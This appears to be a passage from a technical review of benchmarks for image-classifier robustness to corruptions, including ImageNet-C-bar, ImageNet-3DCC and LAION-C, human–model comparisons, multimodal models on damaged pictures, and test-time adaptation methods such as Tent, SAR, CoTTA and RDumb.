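Here $p_c$ is the corruption, whose effect they averaged over 100 random versions, and $\mathbb{A}$ contained 100,000 alterations. For example, suppose the list has only two numbers and fog changes them by (3, 4) on average. If a scheme's three sampled alterations change them by (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−6, 1), its MSD is 1, because the closest alteration, (3, 3), is one unit from fog. The average of the three changes is 4.8 units from fog.

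The main experiment used nine basic operations from AugMix, five geometric and four for colour. Each subset of the nine is a different augmentation scheme, giving $2^9=512$ schemes. Mintun and colleagues trained networks with these schemes and, for each CIFAR-10-C corruption, computed Spearman's rank correlation between the scheme's MSD and the network's error. The correlation is 1 if the schemes have the same order by MSD as by error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with the highest values for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). It was low for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27), so MSD is of little use for those three.

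Part of the correlation could come from variety, because a scheme with more operations is likely to have both a smaller MSD and a lower error. Another of their experiments suggests that similarity also matters by itself. They trained networks on fixed subsets of AugMix's alterations. About 1,000 random alterations worked as well as the full, practically unlimited set. About 100 chosen for their similarity to the test corruptions did slightly better than full AugMix, while choosing the least similar ones lowered accuracy by around five points.

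### Test sets of dissimilar corruptions

If a method's gain comes from its augmentations resembling the test corruptions, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. To check this, Mintun and colleagues made CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"). They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, then selected for each dataset the ten whose features in the network differed most from those of the original corruptions. The ten for CIFAR-10 include ripples, sparkles, a checkerboard and colour fringes. The researchers fixed the selection method before looking at any augmentation method's results.

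They also chose severities at which an ordinarily trained network makes about as many errors as on the original corruptions. Its average error is 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 27.1% on CIFAR-10-C̄, and 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C̄. A method's gain over ordinary training can therefore be compared directly between the old and new corruptions. The table gives these gains in percentage points of plain average error. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of each image, and the adversarial noise training is the method of Rusak and colleagues.

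| Training | Gain on original corruptions | Gain on dissimilar corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| AutoAugment | 7.6 | 6.1 | 80% |
| AugMix | 15.9 | 11.1 | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 10.0 | 3.3 | 33% |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
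| Adversarial noise training | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized ImageNet added | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

Every gain shrank on the new corruptions, and Patch Gaussian's nearly disappeared on ImageNet. AugMix and Patch Gaussian have nearly equal errors on ImageNet-C (49.2% and 49.3%) but differ by more than four points on ImageNet-C̄. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not depend mainly on augmentation. These models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from the old corruptions to the new ones, so the new corruptions are not simply harder for all models.

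AugMix and DeepAugment, which use varied operations, still kept about half or more of their gain. Broad augmentation probably helps with many unknown corruptions because each one happens to resemble some of the alterations used in training.

With only ten corruptions, the averages depend heavily on one or two. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, the errors on ImageNet-C̄ are 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. Blue noise is also a doubtful choice because it looks much like the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, and Mintun and colleagues concede that their measure may have failed in this case. Results for single corruptions are more informative. On CIFAR-10-C̄, AugMix halves the error on circular motion blur (from 11.8% to 5.9%), which is still a blur, but barely changes the error on brown noise (27.2% and 27.8%). Patch Gaussian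 raises the error on colour fringes from 42.9% to 59.5%.

### Corruptions that follow the depth of the scene

ImageNet-3DCC takes a different approach and makes the corruptions more realistic. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance from the camera to each point in the scene, which the original fog program lacks. Their fog follows the standard optical formula

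$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

where $R(x)$ is the clean colour at pixel $x$, $A$ is the light scattered by the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance and $\beta$ is the thickness of the fog. With $\beta=0.1$ per metre, an object five metres away keeps 61% of its own light, and one 30 metres away keeps 5%. Other corruptions put only the near or far part of the scene in focus, or blur close objects more than distant ones when the camera moves.

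ImageNet photographs don't include distances from the camera, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with a neural network called MiDaS. To test the estimates, they took scenes with known distances and corrupted the pictures using either the estimated or the true distances. A vision model's errors on the two sets of pictures had a correlation of 0.79, so the estimates are a reasonable substitute. However, that model predicted which way surfaces face rather than classifying objects.

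The new corruptions are more realistic than the old ones but not very different from them. Kar and colleagues measured how strongly a model's errors under one corruption correlate with its errors under another. The mean correlation was 0.30 between an old and a new corruption and 0.32 between two old ones. For classification, they report similar general trends on both test sets, with some exceptions. Adversarial noise training beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on ImageNet-3DCC, where adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much less.

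Kar and colleagues set the severities in ImageNet-3DCC by how much the picture changes, not by how many errors an ordinary network makes, so a higher error there than on ImageNet-C may mean only that the pictures are harder. Results for single corruptions are still useful, because ImageNet-3DCC includes some that ImageNet-C lacks. *Later Is Better* (2026) lists results at severity 5 for two small vision transformers that discard part of their data to save computation. They averaged about 42% accuracy over the 12 corruptions but 15.5% and 16.7% on bit errors, which imitate a faulty video connection.

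Researchers now sometimes report results on all of these sets together. *Suppress and Diversify* reports results on 100-class versions of ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC, and on a new set that applies the 15 original corruptions to ImageNetV2. It also gives the average of the four results. Two of the four sets use the same 15 corruptions, so half of that average still depends on the corruptions researchers know best.

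### Web photographs that already contain the damage

A classifier trained only on ImageNet has been trained on few badly damaged pictures. Many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures or more, from which nobody has removed the blurred ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. CLIP and similar models score well on ImageNet-C, possibly because their training data included the same kinds of corruption.

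Such a score can still be useful. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier works in the rain may not care whether it was trained on rainy pictures. But the score is poor evidence of how the classifier will handle unexpected corruptions. The same applies to a web-trained model tested on CIFAR-10-C. CIFAR-10-C̄ may not solve this problem, because Mintun and colleagues chose its corruptions to be far from those in CIFAR-10-C, not from those in web images.

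Li and colleagues therefore built a test set from six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | What the program does | From level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Slides random regions sideways and misaligns the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
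| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as columns of short coloured strokes | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes in 16×16-pixel pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells of a 14×14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 |

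(The text of the paper describes the mosaic setting as the number of tiles per side, but a table calls it the tile size, and only the second reading makes the higher levels harder.)

Li and colleagues merged many ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, to make the task manageable for people. LAION-C has 131,040 pictures, from 273 photographs per class, six distortions and five levels, and random guessing would score 6.25%. They tested 58 vision models and compared the results with people's.

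This table shows some of the accuracies, averaged over the five levels. ViT-H is a large vision transformer trained on web pictures and then on ImageNet. The last column gives its accuracy after further training on the LAION-C distortions. "Best model" gives the highest score among the 16 vision models with detailed results, none of which had this further training.

| Accuracy (%) | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | Best model | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned |
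|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

Models rank similarly, but not identically, on LAION-C and ImageNet-C. Kendall's rank correlation over 40 models is 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both test sets.

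### Whether LAION-C is new or only hard

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less like web pictures than ImageNet-C is. The first is the search of LAION-400M, which shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions are common on the web. However, Li and colleagues don't describe a similar search for mosaics or glitched pictures.

The second is difficulty. Models score lower on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, and Li and colleagues infer that LAION-C is probably less familiar to them. But a distortion can also make a picture hard by destroying what it showed. Li and colleagues designed the strongest levels to produce low scores, tuning them until either people or a medium-sized vision transformer did no better than guessing. At level 5, the stickers hide about 92% of the object. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their old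 and new corruptions for an ordinary network.

A corruption can also be new to a model and still be easy. The luminance checkerboard is surely rare on the web, yet one model correctly classifies 98.6% of images with this corruption without ever training on them.

The fine-tuning check helps to separate pictures that are unfamiliar to the model from pictures that are too distorted to classify. Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet training pictures. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The pictures must still have contained enough information to classify them, so the model had lacked experience with the distortion. Some levels did not pass this check. The fine-tuned model scored only 14.3% on stickers at level 5 and 47.7% on the strongest mosaics.

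The paper's two tables disagree on the figures for stickers and geometric shapes. Averaging the results listed by level gives a rise from 45.4% to 61.0% for stickers, and a starting accuracy of 12.3% instead of 64.4% for geometric shapes. Both tables show a gain from fine-tuning, but its size is uncertain. Fine-tuning would also raise scores on ImageNet-C, so Li and colleagues would have made a stronger case that LAION-C is more novel if they had compared the gains on the two datasets.

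The third kind of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of a network's features for two collections of pictures. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This is the most direct of the three measurements, but it has the weakness that Mintun and colleagues found in comparing averages. A model may need only a few similar examples, which would hardly change the average. If one web picture in 100,000 were a photographic mosaic, a collection of 400 million would contain 4,000 of them. Glitched pictures are an established style of digital art, and Li and colleagues took inspiration for their program from a public tool for making them.

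LAION-C is probably less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, but the evidence supports this for the set as a whole, not for each distortion. A better test would be to search for the web images most similar to each distortion, using a measure like the minimal sample distance.

### Comparing models with people

Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 icons. They earned a small bonus for high accuracy. The warm-up used other distortions, so the students could not practise on the ones in the test. They completed 11,400 trials in total.

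The best models roughly matched the best people on mosaics, glitched pictures and vertical lines, and were far ahead on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues contrast this with work from 2018 by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people far outperformed neural networks on distorted pictures. The two studies used different distortions as well as different models, but the LAION-C results include an older design, ResNet-50, which makes the comparison fairer. Trained only on ImageNet, it scored below the average person on all six distortions (19.9% against 47.0% overall). The improvement therefore seems to come from the newer models and their training, not just the choice of distortions.

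Whether people or models are more accurate depends on the distortion. People may have done somewhat worse in this test than they could have, because they had little time and each student saw only two of the six distortions. The best person for a distortion was therefore the best of about six, while the best model was the best of 58. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that people still tend to be more accurate than models on the distortions in an older benchmark, model-vs-human.

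The models' lead on stickers and geometric shapes may also have little to do with recognising objects. Li and colleagues suspect that some models use the background that remains visible, for example by answering "boat" when they detect water. That raises the test score, but these models could misclassify a boat in a car park.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model and a person fail on the same pictures. Error consistency measures this with Cohen's kappa:

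$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each is right on 60% of the pictures. By chance they would match on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of them. If they match on 70%, then $\kappa=(0.70-0.52)/0.48\approx0.38$. On LAION-C, no model family had a kappa with people above about 0.45, and Li and colleagues conclude that newer models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

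That conclusion requires knowing how well people agree with each other, which LAION-C cannot be used to measure because only one person saw each picture. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) calculated this from the model-vs-human data. People agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them, so the low agreement between models and people is not just due to people being inconsistent.

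Xu and colleagues also question the usual meaning of "out-of-distribution", since nobody can list every picture a person has seen. They instead measure how difficult the distorted pictures are for people. For each distortion and level, they convert accuracies to log-odds, subtract the average for clean pictures, and divide by the clean-picture standard deviation. The resulting scores are comparable across distortions, unlike the standard severity levels. People did no better than chance on 11 of the 65 conditions, so those conditions are of little use for comparing mistakes.

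Their scale measures how recognisable distorted pictures are to people, not how new the distortion is to a model. A web-trained model could have seen thousands of examples of a distortion that people find very hard. To find out whether the model has already learned a distortion, a user needs to examine its training data.

### Multimodal models on damaged pictures

Li and colleagues tested two multimodal models, which answer written questions about pictures, on a sample of LAION-C. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both close to the best person's 55.2%. Both models date from 2024, and later ones have replaced them. Tests of newer models mostly use questions or practical tasks instead of the standard image sets, so their results are not comparable with ImageNet-C scores.

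In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues added Gaussian noise to computer-generated scenes and asked ten models about geometry and physics. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a noise test on MMMU-Pro's exam-style questions for GLM-5.3, a language model with an added vision component. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) measures how often models operate simulated devices successfully, and *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tests whether they can recognise a font.

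| Task | Model | Damage | Clean (%) | Damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Geometry and physics | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Noise, σ = 40 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Noise, σ = 40 | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | Noise, σ = 40 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| Exam questions | GLM-5.3 | Noise, σ = 1.0 | 62.7 | 41.3 |
| Household devices | Gemini-3-Flash | JPEG, quality 20 | 55.0 | 51.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Flash | Strong blur | 55.0 | 38.5 |
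| Fonts | Gemini-3-Flash | Blur | 66.7 | 49.4 |
| | GPT-5.2 | Mild JPEG | 53.5 | 61.8 |

These models tolerate moderate noise well. A σ of 40 is presumably on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.16 on ImageNet-C's scale, between severities 2 and 3. GLM-5.3 lost nothing measurable at 0.10 and about 5.6 points at 0.25. The σ of 1.0 in the table is far above any noise level in ImageNet-C. Blur does more harm when the answer depends on small details, such as the icons on a device or the shape of a letter.

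A small drop in accuracy can also mean that the model hardly needed the picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) checked this in *VLM-RobustBench* by asking the same questions without the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 90.2% on a test called MMBench with clean pictures and 42.0% without any. On MMMU-Pro, it scored 35.2% with clean pictures and 23.8% without. They divide the loss from a corruption by the gain from having the picture and call the result "relative corruption error", a name that already has other meanings. The worst corruption lowered the model's MMBench score by 30.2 points, or 63% of the gain from having the picture. On MMMU-Pro, the worst loss was only 9.0 points, but that was 79% of the gain.

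Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models on 133 combinations of alteration type and strength. Averaged over nine of the models, mild glass blur lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while strong darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Resampling and geometric distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest strength. Severity labels therefore predict difficulty as poorly for these models as for ordinary classifiers.

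Recognising the damage is a separate skill. Goyal, Eppa and Kumar (2026), in *DistortBench*, tested 18 multimodal models with four-choice questions about the type and severity of a distortion. The best model scored 61.9%, slightly above the average person (60.2%) but below a majority vote of people (65.7%). A system that should reject bad pictures needs this skill, but a high score would not show that the model can correctly identify what a damaged picture shows.

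Noise, blur and compression are all common in images on the web, so these 2026 results mostly measure how multimodal models handle familiar corruptions. They don't show how the same models would do on a benchmark like LAION-C.

### Choosing a second test set

A second test set is most useful when the researcher chooses it before seeing any results on it. The following steps should avoid most of the problems described above:

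1. **List what the model trained on.** This includes every augmentation and every image collection, including those behind a ready-made model. If the developer has not published the training data, assume that it contains noise, blur and compression.

2. **Compare pictures, not names.** Generate a few hundred augmented pictures and look for any that resemble the test corruptions. With enough computing time, calculate the minimal sample distance, using features from a network trained with only the default augmentation. Do not rely on it for brightness, pixelation or JPEG compression.

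3. **Match the second set to the training.** For a network trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with added augmentation, CIFAR-10-C̄ or ImageNet-C̄ is the natural choice. ImageNet-3DCC is a good addition if the classifier will work with real cameras and video connections. For a web-trained model, use LAION-C. Its distortions do not carry over to CIFAR-10 unchanged, since a single sticker would cover a quarter of a 32×32 picture.

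4. **Run an ordinary baseline on both sets.** Compare each method's gain over that baseline. A higher error on the new set means little by itself if the baseline's error has risen as well. For a multimodal model, also ask the questions without the pictures.

5. **Check that the pictures are still recognisable.** Results from people are the best evidence, and fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on the distortions is a substitute. Report levels that fail both checks separately, such as the strongest stickers in LAION-C.

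6. **Tune on something else.** Hold out corruptions that resemble neither test set. The usual four extra corruptions are too close to the original 15, as Mintun and colleagues also warn.

7. **Publish the result for each corruption, and the settings.** Anyone who generates the pictures also needs to record the random seed and any other pictures the program uses. For example, *Back to Source* (2026) applies LAION-C's distortions to other image sets and states that the mosaic tiles came from 5,000 ImageNet validation pictures, sampled with a fixed seed.

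## Adapting the model at test time

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled test images, whereas the methods described so far leave the classifier fixed once testing begins. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argue that the usual corruption scores underestimate how well models can perform in many real settings, because the same corruption often persists across many images. A dirty lens, for example, leaves the same marks on thousands of pictures. Even without labels, those pictures show how the new images differ from the training images.

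Scores with and without adaptation do not belong in one ranking, because they are measured under different conditions. A fixed model's score estimates how often it is right on a single picture with unexpected damage. An adapted model also has access to other pictures with the same damage, and its answer for one picture can depend on them. For example, an AugMix network with adaptation has an mCE of 51.0, which is better than the 53.6 of DeepAugment with AugMix without adaptation, but adapting the second network as well lowers its mCE to 45.4.

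### Replacing the stored averages

The simplest form of adaptation uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a layer (the output of one filter) separately. During training, the layer computes the channel's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over all the pictures in a batch and all positions in each picture. It then changes every value $x$ to

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

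where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network also stores running averages of the means and variances. An ordinary test uses these stored values, so the answer for one picture does not depend on the rest of the batch.

Corruption makes the stored values wrong. For example, noise strengthens the response of filters that detect fine detail, and fog weakens that of filters that detect contrast. Later layers then receive inputs outside the range they were trained on.

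In an invented example, a channel outputs 2 for each of two cats and 6 for each of two trucks. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so normalizing with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives −1 for the cats and +1 for the trucks. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so only the trucks keep a nonzero value. If fog halves the channel's output, to 1 for the cats and 3 for the trucks, the stored mean and standard deviation give −1.5 for the cats and −0.5 for the trucks. Both are then set to zero, and the channel no longer separates them. Normalizing with the foggy images' own mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1 gives −1 and +1 again.

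Real corruptions also change channels in ways that rescaling can't undo, but the correction still helps substantially. Schneider and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 without changing any of its weights. Nado, Padhy and colleagues reached 60.3 with their own ResNet-50 in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020).

### How many images it takes

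A mean computed from very few pictures is unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix it with the stored mean, as if the stored mean came from $N$ extra pictures:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images in the batch, and the variance is calculated the same way. The table lists ResNet-50's mCE for several combinations.

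| Pictures per batch ($n$) | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

With a single picture, the network does worse than AlexNet at $N=1$, but adapting helps at $N=16$, where the stored values have 94% of the weight. Beyond about 32 pictures, neither the number of pictures nor $N$ matters much. Schneider and colleagues chose $N$ using the four extra corruptions, not the test corruptions.

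Other studies found similar batch sizes sufficient. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7% and found that about 32 pictures were enough. Nado and colleagues saw only small gains beyond 100. They also computed the averages from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, with little loss of accuracy. Predictions then no longer depend on which pictures arrive together.

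### Shifts that new averages do not repair

Recomputing the averages helps when all the pictures have changed in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, ResNet-50's error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. They found no gain on ImageNetV2, and in Nado and colleagues' tests, accuracy there fell from 62.0% to 58.3%. The pictures in ImageNetV2 may be harder, but they don't share a change in appearance that new averages could correct.

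Networks trained on huge collections of pictures also gain little from adaptation. Adaptation lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. It barely changed the mCE of the same design trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures (51.7 before, 51.6 after), and it raised the mCE of a larger version from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that adaptation hurt a network trained on 300 million extra pictures. They suspect that the network's stored averages already reflected many pictures like the corrupted ones.

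### Tent

Tent, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, recomputes the averages and also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Without labels, training cannot reduce the errors directly, so Tent reduces the entropy of the predictions:

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, one of 90% and 10% has 0.33, and a completely certain one has zero. Confident predictions are more often right, so making predictions more confident may also make them more accurate. For each batch, the program does the following:

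1. Compute the means and variances from the batch.
2. Classify the pictures and record the answers.
3. Calculate the average entropy, and move $\gamma$ and $\beta$ one small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Use the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the next batch.

In online adaptation, each update affects only later pictures, whereas in offline adaptation, the model adapts to the whole test set before classifying it.

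On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, a 26-layer ResNet had an error of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new averages and 14.3% with offline Tent. New averages alone gave almost nine tenths of offline Tent's improvement. Across all of ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's error was 49.9% with new averages, 44.0% with online Tent and 42.3% with offline Tent. Neither new averages nor Tent improved results on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2.

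A network can have low entropy without being accurate. For example, a network that predicts "cat" with complete certainty for every image has zero entropy, and Tent's objective does not rule out this solution.

### Small, sorted and mixed batches

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues shuffled the test pictures and adapted to one corruption at a time. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried three harder conditions on ImageNet-C at severity 5: one picture per batch, pictures sorted by class, and all 15 corruptions mixed together. They compared a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, and a vision transformer with layer normalisation. Group and layer normalisation compute their averages within each picture, so they do not depend on the batch.

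The table includes EATA, a successor to Tent that excludes uncertain and repetitive predictions and keeps the weights near their original values. SAR is Niu and colleagues' own method, designed for networks without batch normalisation.

| Accuracy (%) | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **ResNet-50, batch normalisation** | | | | |
| One picture per batch | 18.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
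| Sorted by class | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Mixed corruptions | 18.0 | 2.3 | 26.8 | – |
| **ResNet-50, group normalisation** | | | | |
| One picture per batch | 30.6 | 21.5 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
| Sorted by class | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Mixed corruptions | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| **Vision transformer, layer normalisation** | | | | |
| One picture per batch | 29.9 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 56.3 |
| Sorted by class | 29.9 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
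| Mixed corruptions | 29.9 | 16.5 | 55.7 | 57.1 |

Sorting test images by class does so much harm to batch normalisation because it can erase the signal that identifies the class. In the example of cats and trucks, every image in a foggy batch of only trucks gives 3, so the mean is 3 and subtracting it turns every value into 0. This can happen by accident, because programs often read test files folder by folder, with one class in each folder. Schneider and colleagues warn users to switch on shuffling, which most test programs leave off.

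The other two networks avoid this problem but can still collapse, meaning they give nearly every picture the same label. Niu and colleagues traced the collapse to pictures that produce very large gradients. SAR skips pictures whose entropy is above 2.76 (the maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.9) and looks for settings of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ where small changes hardly affect the entropy. It also restores the original values when the average entropy becomes suspiciously low. This last step matters mainly for a few corruptions. With sorted pictures, it raised the transformer's accuracy on snow from 19.7% to 49.1%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends SAR, also identifies snow and frost as the cases where the first two steps are not enough.

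Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some corruptions falls sharply. With sorted pictures, Tent raised the transformer's average accuracy from 29.9% to 47.3%, but its accuracy fell from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise and from 15.8% to 7.7% on snow.

The effect of batch size depends on the network. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) reports that, with layer normalisation, Tent's results on CIFAR-10-C differed greatly between batch sizes of 1 and 16 but little between 16 and 128. Protecting against sorted pictures can also raise the error on well-mixed ones. The method in *NOTE* (2022) adapts on a stored sample balanced across the predicted classes. On well-mixed CIFAR-100-C pictures, its error was 46.4% with the balancing and 41.0% without.

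### Adapting without a reset

Two test settings are common, and *WISE-ATTA* (2026) uses both. In the episodic setting, the program restores the original model each time the corruption changes. In the continual setting, the model goes through all the corruptions in one run with no resets. The term "episodic" is ambiguous, because Niu and colleagues use it for a version of Tent that resets after every batch.

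In the episodic setting, the program receives a signal when the corruption changes, which may not be available to a camera in use. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) removed that signal. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error was 18.6% with resets and 20.7% without, slightly worse than the 20.4% from new averages alone. Without resets, Tent failed completely on CIFAR-100-C. The table gives the error at five points in the sequence of 15 corruptions, all at severity 5.

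| Error (%) | Gaussian noise (1st) | Defocus blur (4th) | Snow (8th) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) | Average of 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 73.0 | 29.3 | 39.5 | 55.1 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| New averages only | 42.1 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 30.3 | 41.2 | 35.4 |
| Tent, no resets | 37.2 | 37.9 | 58.4 | 82.3 | 90.4 | 60.9 |
| CoTTA | 40.1 | 26.9 | 32.8 | 26.9 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

Tent starts with the lowest error and ends with the highest. Each update treats the network's own predictions as correct, so early mistakes make later ones more likely. Errors cannot build up this way with new averages, because the program recomputes the averages for every batch.

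CoTTA, by Wang, Fink and colleagues, addresses the problem by learning from the predictions of a slowly changing average of the network's past versions. For uncertain images, it averages predictions over 32 altered copies. After each step, it also resets a random 1% of the weights to their original values. Together these changes lowered the CIFAR-10-C error from 20.7% to 16.2%. The alterations include Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, which resemble some of the test corruptions, so part of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of corruption.

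Tent did worse than the unadapted network even when the corruptions changed gradually. With the severity of each corruption rising from 1 to 5 and falling again, Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C was 30.7%, compared with 24.8% for the unadapted network and 10.4% for CoTTA. Most of these images are less severely corrupted than those in the standard sequence, so Tent's high error is probably due to the longer run.

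### Long runs

A continual test can be too short to expose some failures, and its length is easy to overlook. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) uses 10,000 pictures per corruption for CIFAR-10-C and 5,000 for ImageNet-C, which makes 75,000 ImageNet-C pictures in all. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) used all 50,000 ImageNet-C pictures per corruption and found that even the full 750,000 were too few to expose some failures.

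The Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark has 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two corruptions, one of which fades as the other grows. CCC sets their strengths so that an unadapted ResNet-50 stays at roughly the same accuracy throughout. If an adapted model's accuracy falls, the cause is then the adaptation rather than harder images.

| Accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) | ImageNet-C in sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
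|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New averages only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is EATA without the rule that keeps the weights near their original values. RDumb is ETA with a full reset every 1,000 batches of 64 pictures. Press and colleagues chose this interval using the extra corruptions. On CCC-Medium, the resets raise ETA's accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. CoTTA was designed for long-term adaptation, but it ends up less accurate than the unadapted network on all three CCC tests. EATA is more accurate than the unadapted network with ResNet-50 but not with a vision transformer, where it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

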